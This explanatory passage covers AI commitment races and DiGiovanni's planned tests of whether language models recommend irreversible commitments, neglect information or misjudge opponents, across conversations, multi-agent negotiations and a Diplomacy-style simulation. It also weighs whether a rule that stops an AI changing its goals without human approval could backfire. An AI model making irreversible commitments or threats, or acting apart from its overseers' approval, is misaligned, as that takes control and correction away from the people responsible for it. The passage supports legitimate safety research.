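Developers could leave these problems to future AI systems, which may be much better at solving them. Kokotajlo would do this in part, by having a system avoid thinking in detail about what its adversaries might commit to until it had found good bargaining strategies. DiGiovanni thinks leaving everything to the systems would be complacent, because a system that is good at working alone, or at organising people who want the same thing, may still be bad at commitment races. People could also make poor commitments on behalf of early systems before consulting them. For example, developers worried about losing control might forbid a system ever to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

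DiGiovanni's research agenda includes plans to test how current models handle such choices. The tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for the commitment. They would also check whether models fail to gather relevant information when they have the time and tools, and whether they misjudge how other parties would respond. Testing would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to simulated environments such as a version of the board game Diplomacy.

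DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of explanatory material. This concerns how well models reason about one remedy, not how often they make threats or give in to them. He expects clear failures to appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and he is unsure how well the behaviour of today's models predicts that of later ones. A model's answers in a conversation may also differ from what it does when it controls real resources and the other side has already committed itself.
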